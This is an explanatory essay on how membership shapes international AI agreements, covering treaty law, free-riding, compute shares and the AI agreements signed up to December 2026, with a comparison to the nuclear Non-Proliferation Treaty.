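# Global AI treaties or small coalitions of allies: how membership shapes an agreement

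## Why the number of members matters

A binding international agreement on artificial intelligence would commit governments to rules for themselves and for the companies on their territory. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for agreements to reduce the risks of advanced general-purpose AI. Anyone drafting such an agreement has to decide what to restrict, how to check that everyone complies, and which states to include. Much of what the agreement can achieve depends on that last choice.

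An agreement might bar anyone from training an AI model with more than a set number of calculations, and either 10 states or 190 might sign it. The number of calculations used to train a model is called its training compute, and it is a rough stand-in for how capable the model will be. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar approach. It would tie national regulation to training compute, with an international agency to monitor it and a ban on advanced chip imports for any state whose regulation the agency has not certified.

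If only ten countries sign an agreement, developers elsewhere can ignore its rules, and companies in the ten can move their training runs to a country that has not signed. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) calls such moves "regulatory flight". CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, similarly argues that even if the United States regulated strictly, developers in places with looser rules could still release dangerous systems that affect the whole world. The advantage of a ten-country agreement is that only ten governments have to agree, and they can choose one another.

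If 190 countries sign a treaty, a company has almost nowhere to move to avoid the rules, but 190 governments have to agree to them first. Many of those governments have no developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) to regulate, and some, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, may see safety requirements as a barrier to ever having any. The treaty would also leave out three of the United Nations' 193 member states. If two of those are the United States and China, it would not cover most of the training it is meant to limit.

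An agreement among a small, chosen group of states is *minilateral*. It can also be multilateral, since the classic definition, which *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) takes from the political scientist John Ruggie, requires only that at least three states follow general rules. A minilateral agreement is distinct because its members choose who can join.

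### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a signature usually commits a state to very little. On serious matters, a state normally signs first and consents to the obligations later, when it *ratifies* the treaty. The gap gives the government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. In the meantime, a signatory must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state that signed the training cap and then rushed through an enormous training run before ratifying would probably breach that duty, though it could end the duty by announcing that it no longer meant to join.

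Drafters of a multilateral treaty commonly include a *minimum participation clause*, which requires a fixed number of states to consent before the treaty enters into force. Some clauses also require that certain kinds of state be among them. Without such a clause, the default is that every state that negotiated the text must consent, so any one of them can delay its entry into force.

Choosing the threshold is hard because a treaty can meet it and still achieve little. The economist Scott Barrett gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). After the United States declined to ratify, the protocol could take effect only if Russia ratified, which it did. But Barrett judged that without the United States, the protocol would not materially reduce the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere.

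Once a treaty is in force, the states that have consented to it are its *parties* and must perform it in good faith. Under the Vienna Convention, it creates no duties for other states without their consent. A treaty rule can in time become customary law for all states, but an AI agreement drafted this decade should not depend on that. The treaty's text determines whether other states can join later, by *accession*, and whether that option is open to all states or only to a limited list.

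Size also affects how easily a state can join on its own terms. A *reservation* is a joining state's statement exempting itself from part of a treaty. If only a few states negotiated the treaty and their agreement depends on all of them applying the whole text, every party must accept a reservation before it takes effect. In an ordinary large treaty, one other state's acceptance is enough for the reserving state to join, and a state that stays silent for twelve months counts as having accepted. Drafters can forbid reservations, but they risk losing states that want one.

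A party may leave on whatever terms the treaty sets, or at any time if all the parties agree. If the treaty has no exit clause, a party can withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give twelve months' notice. The right to suspend compliance after another party's breach matters more for AI. Any party may do so if the breach is serious and the treaty is of a kind where such a breach radically changes everyone else's position. The training cap looks like that kind of treaty, since few governments would stay below the cap while a rival trained above it, so one violator could free all the other members to stop complying.

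A *declaration* usually involves none of this. Governments often choose the word because they want to state an aspiration without taking on legal duties, as they did with the Rio Declaration of 1992. But a declaration can still be a treaty if the governments intend to bind themselves, as the United Kingdom and China did in the 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that AI diplomacy would have to begin with non-binding texts, because negotiating and ratifying conventions is slow and, on many AI issues, would be impossible for some years. Signing such a text requires little of a government, so a long list of signatories is weak evidence that any of them will change course.

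### Public goods and free-riding

A state can tax its people to fund an army and jail those who refuse to pay, but no world government can do the same to states. An agreement between states therefore has to be what Barrett calls "self-enforcing", meaning that states must find it in their own interest to join and to keep their promises.

This is a problem because much of what an AI agreement would supply is a *public good*, which means that one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be shut out. Barrett's example is star-gazing. If a town dims its lights, everyone nearby gets a better view of the meteor shower, including the people who left their own lights on, so each person has little reason to dim theirs.

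The same goes for the training cap. Suppose ten states hold back, making a catastrophe less likely. The eleventh state is safer too, although it has given up nothing, and it may pick up the business that companies in the ten have lost. This is *free-riding*, or benefiting from others' restraint without holding back oneself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes it among companies, each of which gains when its competitors improve their security and would rather not pay for its own. Rival states face the same temptation, but they also fear each other. Blomquist and colleagues note that a government may hesitate to spend on safety if it suspects that its competitor will put the same resources into offensive AI. All the states could be better off if they all held back, yet each may still do better by carrying on. Economists have modelled this incentive to see how many states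 can resist it.

Some things that matter for AI safety can be withheld from outsiders, so they are not public goods. A satellite network can serve one more user at no loss to the others, but its owner can exclude people, which makes it a *club good*. Testing tools and safety methods can also be club goods if governments keep them secret for an advantage. Advanced chips are even easier to withhold, since each chip can be in only one data centre at a time. This explains the import ban in the 2025 proposal for a compute-based regime. The regime's members could not stop outsiders from benefiting from a safer world, but they could stop selling them chips. A *club*, in this sense, is a group whose members get benefits that outsiders do not, or avoid penalties that outsiders face.

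### Three ways that efforts combine

How much harm one absent state can do depends on how the efforts of different states combine. Economists distinguish three patterns.

In some problems, every contribution adds to a total, and only the total matters. Climate change works this way, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it is emitted. For AI, Blomquist and colleagues place shared standards for safety assessment in this category. Spending on open safety research may be a clearer example, since a published result from Seoul is worth as much as one from Toronto. The absence of small countries has little effect on such problems. Anomaly (2009), reviewing a later book by Barrett, notes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to affect the climate significantly, whether or not they cooperate. Large countries that stay out matter much more, and they can also undo what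 others achieve. When some countries cut pollution, their industries' costs rise, production shifts to countries that have not cut, and pollution there increases. Barrett calls this trade leakage, and its counterpart in AI is regulatory flight.

Other problems, known as *best-shot* problems, need only one success. Researchers in a single country developed the polio vaccines that the whole world now uses. Similarly, if one laboratory found a reliable way to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within set limits, everyone could adopt it. These problems need money and talent in one place, and a willingness to share the result. There is little reason to recruit 190 states to solve them, although governments may still underspend in the hope that someone else will pay.

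In *weakest-link* problems, everyone's safety depends on the least careful actor. Smallpox threatened every country for as long as it circulated in one. Similarly, a single AI developer anywhere in the world could endanger everyone by releasing a model that helps people make a biological weapon, however careful other developers are. Barrett argues that a treaty may be the wrong instrument for such problems, because success needs every state and states are free to stay out of treaties. The World Health Organization partly avoids this difficulty by applying its regulations to all member states except those that expressly reject them.

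The training cap could belong to the adding-up kind or the weakest-link kind, depending on what one fears. If the fear is that AI in general is advancing too fast for society to adapt, ten states with most of the world's chips can deliver most of the benefit. If the fear is that a single system will escape human control, the cap fails if one state trains that system, even if the other 189 comply. But a state without the chips or the engineers to train a frontier model cannot violate the cap, whether or not it has signed. For now, that leaves a fairly short list of states whose absence would be dangerous, and the list would grow if frontier training became cheaper or chips spread.

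### Counting states and counting activity

*Breadth*, or how widely an agreement reaches, can be measured by counting the states that take part or by adding up their share of the activity that the agreement regulates. The two measures roughly agree for many treaties, but not for frontier AI.

According to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The arithmetic for different memberships is simple:

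| Parties | Number of states | Share of AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 1 | 72% |
| United States and China | 2 | about 82% |
| Every other member of the United Nations | 191 | at most about 18% |

The exact shares depend on the measure. In an earlier Epoch AI count, from May 2025, which covered only large clusters of AI chips, the United States had about three-quarters of the total and China had 15%, while Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares. The United States and China together have an even larger share of the computing used to train frontier models. They account for nearly all of it in a chart by Dror Poleg, which draws on Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026.

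One could also count countries by chip production or by ownership of computing power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, so an agreement could include every UN member state and still leave out the place where those chips are made. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some of their data centres are abroad. A treaty applies to each party's territory unless its drafters provide otherwise, so a cap that the United States accepted might not cover an American company's data centre in a country that stayed out.

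An agreement's *depth*, as distinct from either kind of breadth, is how much it changes its parties' behavior compared with having no agreement. If the negotiators set the training cap at ten times the largest run anyone has planned, all 193 states can join without changing what they do. A state with no frontier developers also gives up nothing today by joining, though its membership closes off one place where a developer might later move.

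### Where to start, and what is in dispute

The four main proposals differ on which states should join first. One would open the agreement to every state from the outset, on the grounds that AI built anywhere can do harm everywhere. Another would start with allied democracies, which would agree on strict terms and admit others later. A third would have the United States and China settle the terms between themselves, since they do nearly all the frontier training. The fourth would start with *middle powers*, states other than those two with real economic or diplomatic weight, which would pool their influence instead of waiting for the United States and China to agree.

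Supporters of these proposals disagree on four points. The first is how many states can keep a burdensome promise when each would gain by free-riding on the others. The second is whether a club's benefits and penalties, such as access to chips, would persuade outsiders to join or drive them to build a rival supply. The third is whether each additional member weakens the terms, because negotiators have to satisfy the most reluctant government. The fourth is whether a small agreement outlasts a large one or falls apart as soon as one important member leaves.

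## The AI agreements signed so far, and who joined them

By December 2026, governments had joined AI agreements ranging in size from a United Nations process open to all 193 member states to an understanding between two presidents. Only two of the main agreements are treaties, and the others are political statements.

### The United Nations process

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies without a vote. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess the evidence each year but do not prescribe policies. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where governments discuss that evidence with companies, academics and civil society groups. Every member state can take part, which makes this the widest AI arrangement in existence. It asks nothing of them beyond talking, and it covers only non-military AI. (Governments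 discuss autonomous weapons in separate UN talks.)

The United States let the founding resolution pass but voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two, with Paraguay casting the other vote against.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and worked from a preliminary report by the panel. The panel had found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), and judged that AI governance was still largely voluntary and mostly happened inside companies. The meeting's main result was a proposal called the "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives without putting a global regulator above them. Costa Rica suggested aiming for a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. That might mean shared terminology,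 comparable risk categories and incident reports that regulators in different countries can all use. A developer in a poorer country could then show several governments that its system is safe without paying for a separate certification for each one.

Chatham House thinks the Dialogue is worth holding, mainly for countries outside the rivalry between the United States and China. It says bluntly that the process cannot impose binding limits on either country. A General Assembly resolution created the Dialogue, so a new Secretary-General could not abolish it alone, but could neglect it.

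### The summit declarations

Governments have also met at a series of AI summits, which the United Kingdom began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Each summit has ended with a non-binding text, and the signatories have changed every time.

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that frontier AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm, and that they would work together to identify the risks. Both the United States and China signed, but no signatory promised to restrict anything.

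In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU tried to be more specific. They signed a statement that committed them to work on risk thresholds, the points at which a model's dangers would become severe unless someone reduced them. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign. Separately, sixteen companies at the summit, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. The companies' promise is voluntary, but no government has accepted anything as close to a limit on frontier development at any of the summits.

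At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, for different reasons. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. A stricter text might have won over the British but still not the Americans.

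All three governments were back among the more than 80 that endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which was also voluntary. Global Partners Digital, a civil society group that attended the summit, reports in *The AI Governance Void* (2026) that the programme covered virtually every AI topic and that the discussions were too fragmented to build a coalition around any particular rule. The group was left asking where meaningful progress could realistically happen next. Switzerland will host the next summit.

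### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI was the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council is an organisation of 46 European states, separate from the EU. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and its first ten signatories were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Norway, Moldova, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the EU (Eunews, 2024). Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, and Uruguay signed that September. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). China has not signed.

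Ratification has gone much more slowly. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, and that summer the Council of Europe still counted no other ratifications. The convention needs five, at least three of them from Council member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. Because the EU is not a member state of the Council, at least three of the four ratifications still needed that summer had to come from states that are.

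The Council's leaflet lists "all G7 members" among the signatories, but this must include France, Germany and Italy through the EU's signature, since the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* has no separate entry for them. The United States signed for itself under President Biden but has not ratified, so it has little obligation beyond not defeating the convention's purpose.

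Once the convention is in force, its parties will have to make sure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess the systems' risks and offer remedies to people they harm. These duties apply in full to public authorities and companies that act for them. For all other companies, each party chooses between applying the convention and taking "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the second option when it signed, and the EU attached a declaration on private companies when it ratified.

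The exemptions matter more for frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. A company could therefore carry out the largest training run in history without the convention applying until release. Enforcement is also light, since parties will report to a conference of all the parties that cannot punish anyone.

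### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed an intergovernmental body for AI in 2025, and for a year no country formally announced that it would join. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Stan (2026) notes in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China and that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the ceremony.

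The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). That accounts for 28 of the 29, so at most one other founder can be from Europe, the Americas or Oceania. The United States and the EU did not join, though the EU may not have had the choice. EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026) reported that the European Commission had received no formal invitation as of 23 October.

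China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reports that the founders have agreed to create an independent body that will follow the purposes of the UN Charter and promote cooperation on "beneficial, safe and equitable" AI. China presents it as a response to the wishes of the Global South, and one of its aims is to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and countries that lack it. None of the terms China Daily describes would restrict what members may build or penalise them for building it. This may attract countries with no frontier developers, since they are promised a share of the benefits without having to give anything up.

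### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica, the main American-led group, has the narrower purpose of securing the supplies that AI depends on, from critical minerals to chips and energy. The United States launched it on 12 December 2025 with Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and by late January Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had become the eighth and ninth signatories (Hudson Institute, 2026).

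Pax Silica grew quickly. India joined, and in June 2026 the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the EU had signed. Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed the initiative, expected that month's additions to bring the total to 24, according to Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*. One of the newcomers, Kazakhstan, is neither a treaty ally of the United States nor a maker of advanced chips. Signing committed members to little, since the Commission confirmed that the declaration was a political statement with no legal force. Even so, France objected that the initiative was an attempt to "colonize Europe". The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported that 35 countries also signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity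 at the June meeting.

Fewer governments signed the next text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, which some of the members adopted on 15 November 2026 at a retreat in San Francisco. Some news reports say nine governments signed, but the State Department's release, which Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) summarises at length, lists ten. Four are in South and East Asia (Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India), three are in the Middle East (Qatar, Israel and the United Arab Emirates), and the other three are the United Kingdom, Australia and the United States.

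The lower number comes from a *Financial Times* list that omits Singapore. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026) repeats that list. Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) has a State Department photograph of the signing, and the caption includes Singapore.

Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign soon afterwards. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published on 3 December, still lists ten signatories, but its dateline is 17 November, so it doesn't establish whether the Europeans later signed. They were already hesitant before the retreat. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU governments disliked the draft's vague definitions, feared for their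 freedom to regulate, and objected to the word "superintelligence". The word normally means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, but the Trump administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI.

The ten governments agreed to protect sensitive technology and the infrastructure that the supply chain depends on. The technology includes materials, software and know-how as well as finished chips, and the infrastructure includes ports, power grids and data networks. The governments promised to enforce their national rules against theft and hostile control of these assets more strongly, and they proposed five working groups to coordinate the rest. Helberg argues that they should do this jointly because the know-how to design a chip, the machine that makes it and the port that ships it may all be in different countries.

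The signatories have neither agreed on a common list of controlled technologies nor set up binding export restrictions, as the Chinese portal 凤凰网 noted in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). In March the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent. In August the department invited bids for a cargo-checking system worth up to $50 million, starting in Panama.

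The ten members on the day of signing did not include Taiwan or the Netherlands, which is an obvious gap. Taiwan makes nearly all of the leading AI chips, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines print the most advanced ones.

The declaration does not name China, but its references to economic coercion, non-market practices and unauthorised technology transfers leave little doubt that China is the target. Beijing took it that way. Asked about the agreement the next day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI is "a shared asset of humanity" and that countries should not form exclusive groupings or divide along ideological lines, according to the transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026). She would not say whether Xi Jinping would raise the matter with Donald Trump that week. The state newspaper Science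 and Technology Daily was harsher. Its article *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the group an "exclusive small circle" and argued that shutting China out would raise costs, slow innovation and lose the members' own companies a market.

These are statements of position, and China has an interest in discouraging a group that wants to depend on it less. Beijing's response was also mild. It announced no retaliation at the press conference, and the presidents' meeting went ahead.

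### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen, China, in November. Much of the interest in a two-party agreement comes from these meetings, so it matters which results the two governments put in writing.

After the Washington summit, the US and Chinese governments said in written statements that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. They scheduled a dialogue on AI for November and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave little detail, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

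An incident channel could still be valuable. If an AI system in one country began attacking computers in the other, a quick call might stop the victim from treating an accident as an act of war. But the two governments would use the channel after something had gone wrong. Neither promised to build less powerful systems, test them before release or let the other inspect them.

The Shenzhen result is less clear. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters account of the interview, refers to "other safeguards" but lists none, and mentions no signed document. So the evidence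 for the commitment is one participant's description of a conversation. That description leaves open what counts as a major action, and whether approving a machine's recommendation in a few seconds counts as taking part.

If Bessent's description is right, the presidents went further than Biden and Xi did in November 2024. Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

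Neither understanding covers civilian development. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that rules could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). In the same week, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration and tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent told CNBC that the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

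### Which agreements include both powers

The table sets the agreements side by side, from the widest to the narrowest within each kind.

| Agreement | Participants | United States | China | What they agreed to do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | Voted against the panel's members | Included | Discuss the evidence | First meeting held; next in 2027 |
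| New Delhi declaration (2026) | More than 80 countries | Signed | Signed | Cooperate voluntarily | Non-binding |
| Paris statement (2025) | About 60 countries | Refused | Signed | Pursue inclusive, sustainable AI | Non-binding |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Identify frontier risks together | Non-binding |
| Seoul ministers' statement (2024) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Work on risk thresholds | Non-binding |
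| WAICO agreement | 29 countries | Outside | Founder | Run a cooperation body | Signed July 2026 |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories | Signed, not ratified | Outside | Protect rights, democracy and the rule of law | One of five ratifications at the summer 2026 count |
| Pax Silica declaration | About 24 members | Leader | Outside | Strengthen supply chains | Non-binding |
| San Francisco Declaration | 10 countries at signing | Leader | Outside | Protect technology and infrastructure | Non-binding; working groups proposed |
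| Trump–Xi incident channel | 2 countries | Included | Included | Set up a channel for AI incidents | Announced September 2026 |

None of these agreements limits how powerful an AI system anyone may train. The United States and China have both signed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, and both belong to the UN process, but none of the three is binding. Neither treaty has both countries as signatories. For their own September announcement, each government issued a separate statement, so they did not sign a common text on AI.

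The San Francisco group has much more computing power than WAICO because it includes the United States. WAICO has nearly three times as many members, but China's share of the world's computing power is far smaller than the American share. The San Francisco group could cap training runs on most of the world's frontier computing without adding members. Its members have instead agreed to protect the supplies that make larger runs possible.

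The weakness of AI agreements is hard to blame on the number of countries involved. The agreements with many members are weak, but small groups have not agreed to limit frontier AI either. Two governments meeting alone produced a channel for incidents, and ten like-minded governments produced working groups on supply chains. The leader of the country with most of the computing power does not want a limit.

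## The case for an agreement open to every state

Supporters of a universal agreement want any government to be able to join from the first day, including governments that distrust each other and those with no AI industry. Such a treaty can still take effect with a few dozen members rather than all 193, as the nuclear treaty that supporters most often cite did.

Ryan (2026) makes a short version of the case in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a June 2026 reply to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had called for independent tests of the most powerful models and for governments to have the power to block models that fail. He also wanted a coalition of democracies to coordinate regulation, share advanced chips among its members and keep them from adversaries. Ryan welcomed the tests but not the coalition. Amodei treats universal participation as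 a long-term aspiration, whereas Ryan thinks drafters have to design for it from the start.

### Harm, inspection and consent

Ryan begins with harms that would affect countries inside and outside the coalition, such as a pathogen designed with a frontier model's help or a system that escaped its developers' control. Poorer countries could suffer badly, since many have hospitals with little spare capacity, weak cyber defences and economies that depend on a few digital platforms. Ryan complains that the developing world appears only once in Amodei's essay, as a recipient of benefits that the coalition might choose to hand out.

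Every country has a stake in the outcome, but a country's membership makes others safer only if someone there could cause the harm. Few countries can train a frontier model, but misuse could happen in many more, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with suitable hardware can run it anywhere.

Ryan's next argument concerns verification. Inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, which may not be in countries whose governments already trust one another. A coalition of democracies could send inspectors to London and Tokyo, but it would have no right to enter a data centre in China. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that states may cooperate only if they can check each other's compliance, and adds that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation in itself.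 That rule would bind only the parties to the agreement, so a state outside it could turn inspectors away without breaking any commitment.

The argument is a good one for including China but a weaker one for including every state. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites figures from the UN's telecommunications agency showing that more than 150 countries have none of the computing hubs used for AI work. Inspectors in those countries would have little to look at today.

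Finally, Ryan argues that states are more likely to cooperate with rules they helped to write. He thinks a small coalition poses a particular problem for democracies, because they claim authority from the consent of the governed but would be writing rules for people they had excluded.

Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argue for the UN on the same grounds. They concede that the G7 group of rich democracies and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, can move faster on technical standards. But they count 118 countries that existing international AI initiatives leave out, and they expect rules written by such groups to reflect the power of the few states and companies that dominate AI. They argue that only the UN can bring together the states that regulate AI, the companies that build it and the communities it affects.

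Under one proposal, governments would negotiate a single framework document with six annexes. One annex would set up common tests and risk categories for frontier models. Another would widen access to computing power and data, and a third would help governments recognise each other's paperwork without adopting identical laws. The work would take 24 months and end with a text for the General Assembly.

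None of the annexes would cap training or give anyone the power to stop a dangerous model. Ryan goes further and wants a General Assembly process for verifying frontier AI, with the most exposed countries playing a central role in setting testing standards. He also wants a body with wide membership that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

### What developing countries have asked for

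If legitimacy comes from the consent of the states now left out, what those states want matters. Their main negotiating bloc at the UN is the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries that usually speaks jointly with China. The group set out its position during talks on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN text on digital technology that governments adopted in September 2024.

The Group of 77 (2024) asked for the full and equal participation of all countries in decisions about AI governance, a leading role for the UN, and technology transfer on favourable terms. It complained that the organisers' issues paper had left out technology transfer. Governments with few diplomats to cover the subject benefit less from equal membership. The group also asked for more time between readings of the draft, because small delegations have to consult many national bodies before they can take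 a position.

Negotiators discussed money throughout those talks, according to the South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025). Lynch (2024) drew on internal negotiating documents to report, in *At UN, China seeks greater state control over internet*, that China was pressing for national sovereignty over the internet while trying to secure access to advanced Western technology.

Developing countries raised the same priorities when governments negotiated the UN's AI panel and Global Dialogue. In June 2025 the Group of 77 and China said they could not support the draft as it stood, and Global Partners Digital (2025) reported that they wanted the arrangements to put support for developing countries first. At the Dialogue's first meeting, the Group of 77 (2026) said it would judge success by whether more developing countries gained knowledge, infrastructure, financing and technology. Tanner,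 Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that, in the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

The governments whose consent would make a safety treaty legitimate mainly want more AI. The case for including them still holds, because many may be willing to accept limits in exchange for technology, as non-nuclear states did in the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

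### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 1 July 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined, although they had thousands of warheads aimed at each other. The treaty is an example of what Ryan calls an institution built for rivals as well as friends.

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party counts as non-nuclear, even if it builds nuclear weapons later. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), sets out in full the different terms the two groups accepted.

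| | Nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear states |
|---|---|---|
| What they gave up | Transferring nuclear weapons to anyone, or helping non-nuclear states to make them | Making or acquiring nuclear weapons |
| Inspection | None required | Safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| What they got | Fewer nuclear rivals, and no deadline for giving up their own weapons | The right to peaceful nuclear energy, and help in developing it |
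| Disarmament | Negotiate in good faith | Negotiate in good faith |

The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957. The treaty also bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially made to process it, to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards cover the material. This gives even a state outside the treaty a reason to accept some inspection.

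The NPT took effect in 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and 40 other states had ratified it. France and China did not join until 1992, so for 22 years the treaty operated without two of the five states it recognised as nuclear powers. UNODA's overview page, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, now counts 191 states that have joined, including North Korea despite its announced withdrawal. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never joined. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly has them.

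When governments were negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), some forecasters expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within 20 years. Today there are nine. The NPT doesn't fully explain the difference, because American security guarantees, export controls and the cost of a weapons programme also held countries back. Still, a treaty open to all states, and joined by nearly all of them, has coexisted with far less proliferation than people feared.

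The NPT's membership record gives less support to the idea that states obey the rules they helped to write. Most of today's parties had no part in drafting the treaty, yet nearly all have kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons. India took part in the negotiations but refused to sign because it considered the treaty discriminatory.

### Would a similar bargain work for AI?

The NPT requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. An AI treaty copied from it would send inspectors to Kenya and Portugal but not to the leading American and Chinese laboratories. Nuclear states could accept the NPT's arrangement because their main worry was new nuclear powers. But if the worry is that a developer will lose control of a very capable system, the existing leaders are the most likely source of the accident. The NPT is therefore a poor model by Ryan's own test, which is that inspectors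 must go where the risks are.

Detection is also harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work comparing the two technologies and notes that chips, unlike uranium, give off no detectable radiation. Uranium also cannot be copied, whereas leaked or published weights can spread to thousands of computers in a day, and controls on chips would then do much less good. The review also cites the researcher Mauricio Baker, who is more hopeful. He thinks inspectors could reduce the problem to a level nuclear inspectors have handled before if they concentrate on hardware and governments develop the methods early enough. Although a single chip is easy to smuggle, data centres big enough for frontier training are hard to hide because they need a great deal of electricity and cooling.

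The NPT also relies on distinguishing nuclear energy from nuclear weapons. A state without nuclear weapons may run reactors as long as it doesn't divert the fuel to weapons use. An AI model that helps a chemist find a drug may also help someone make a poison, so a right to peaceful use would be much harder to define for AI.

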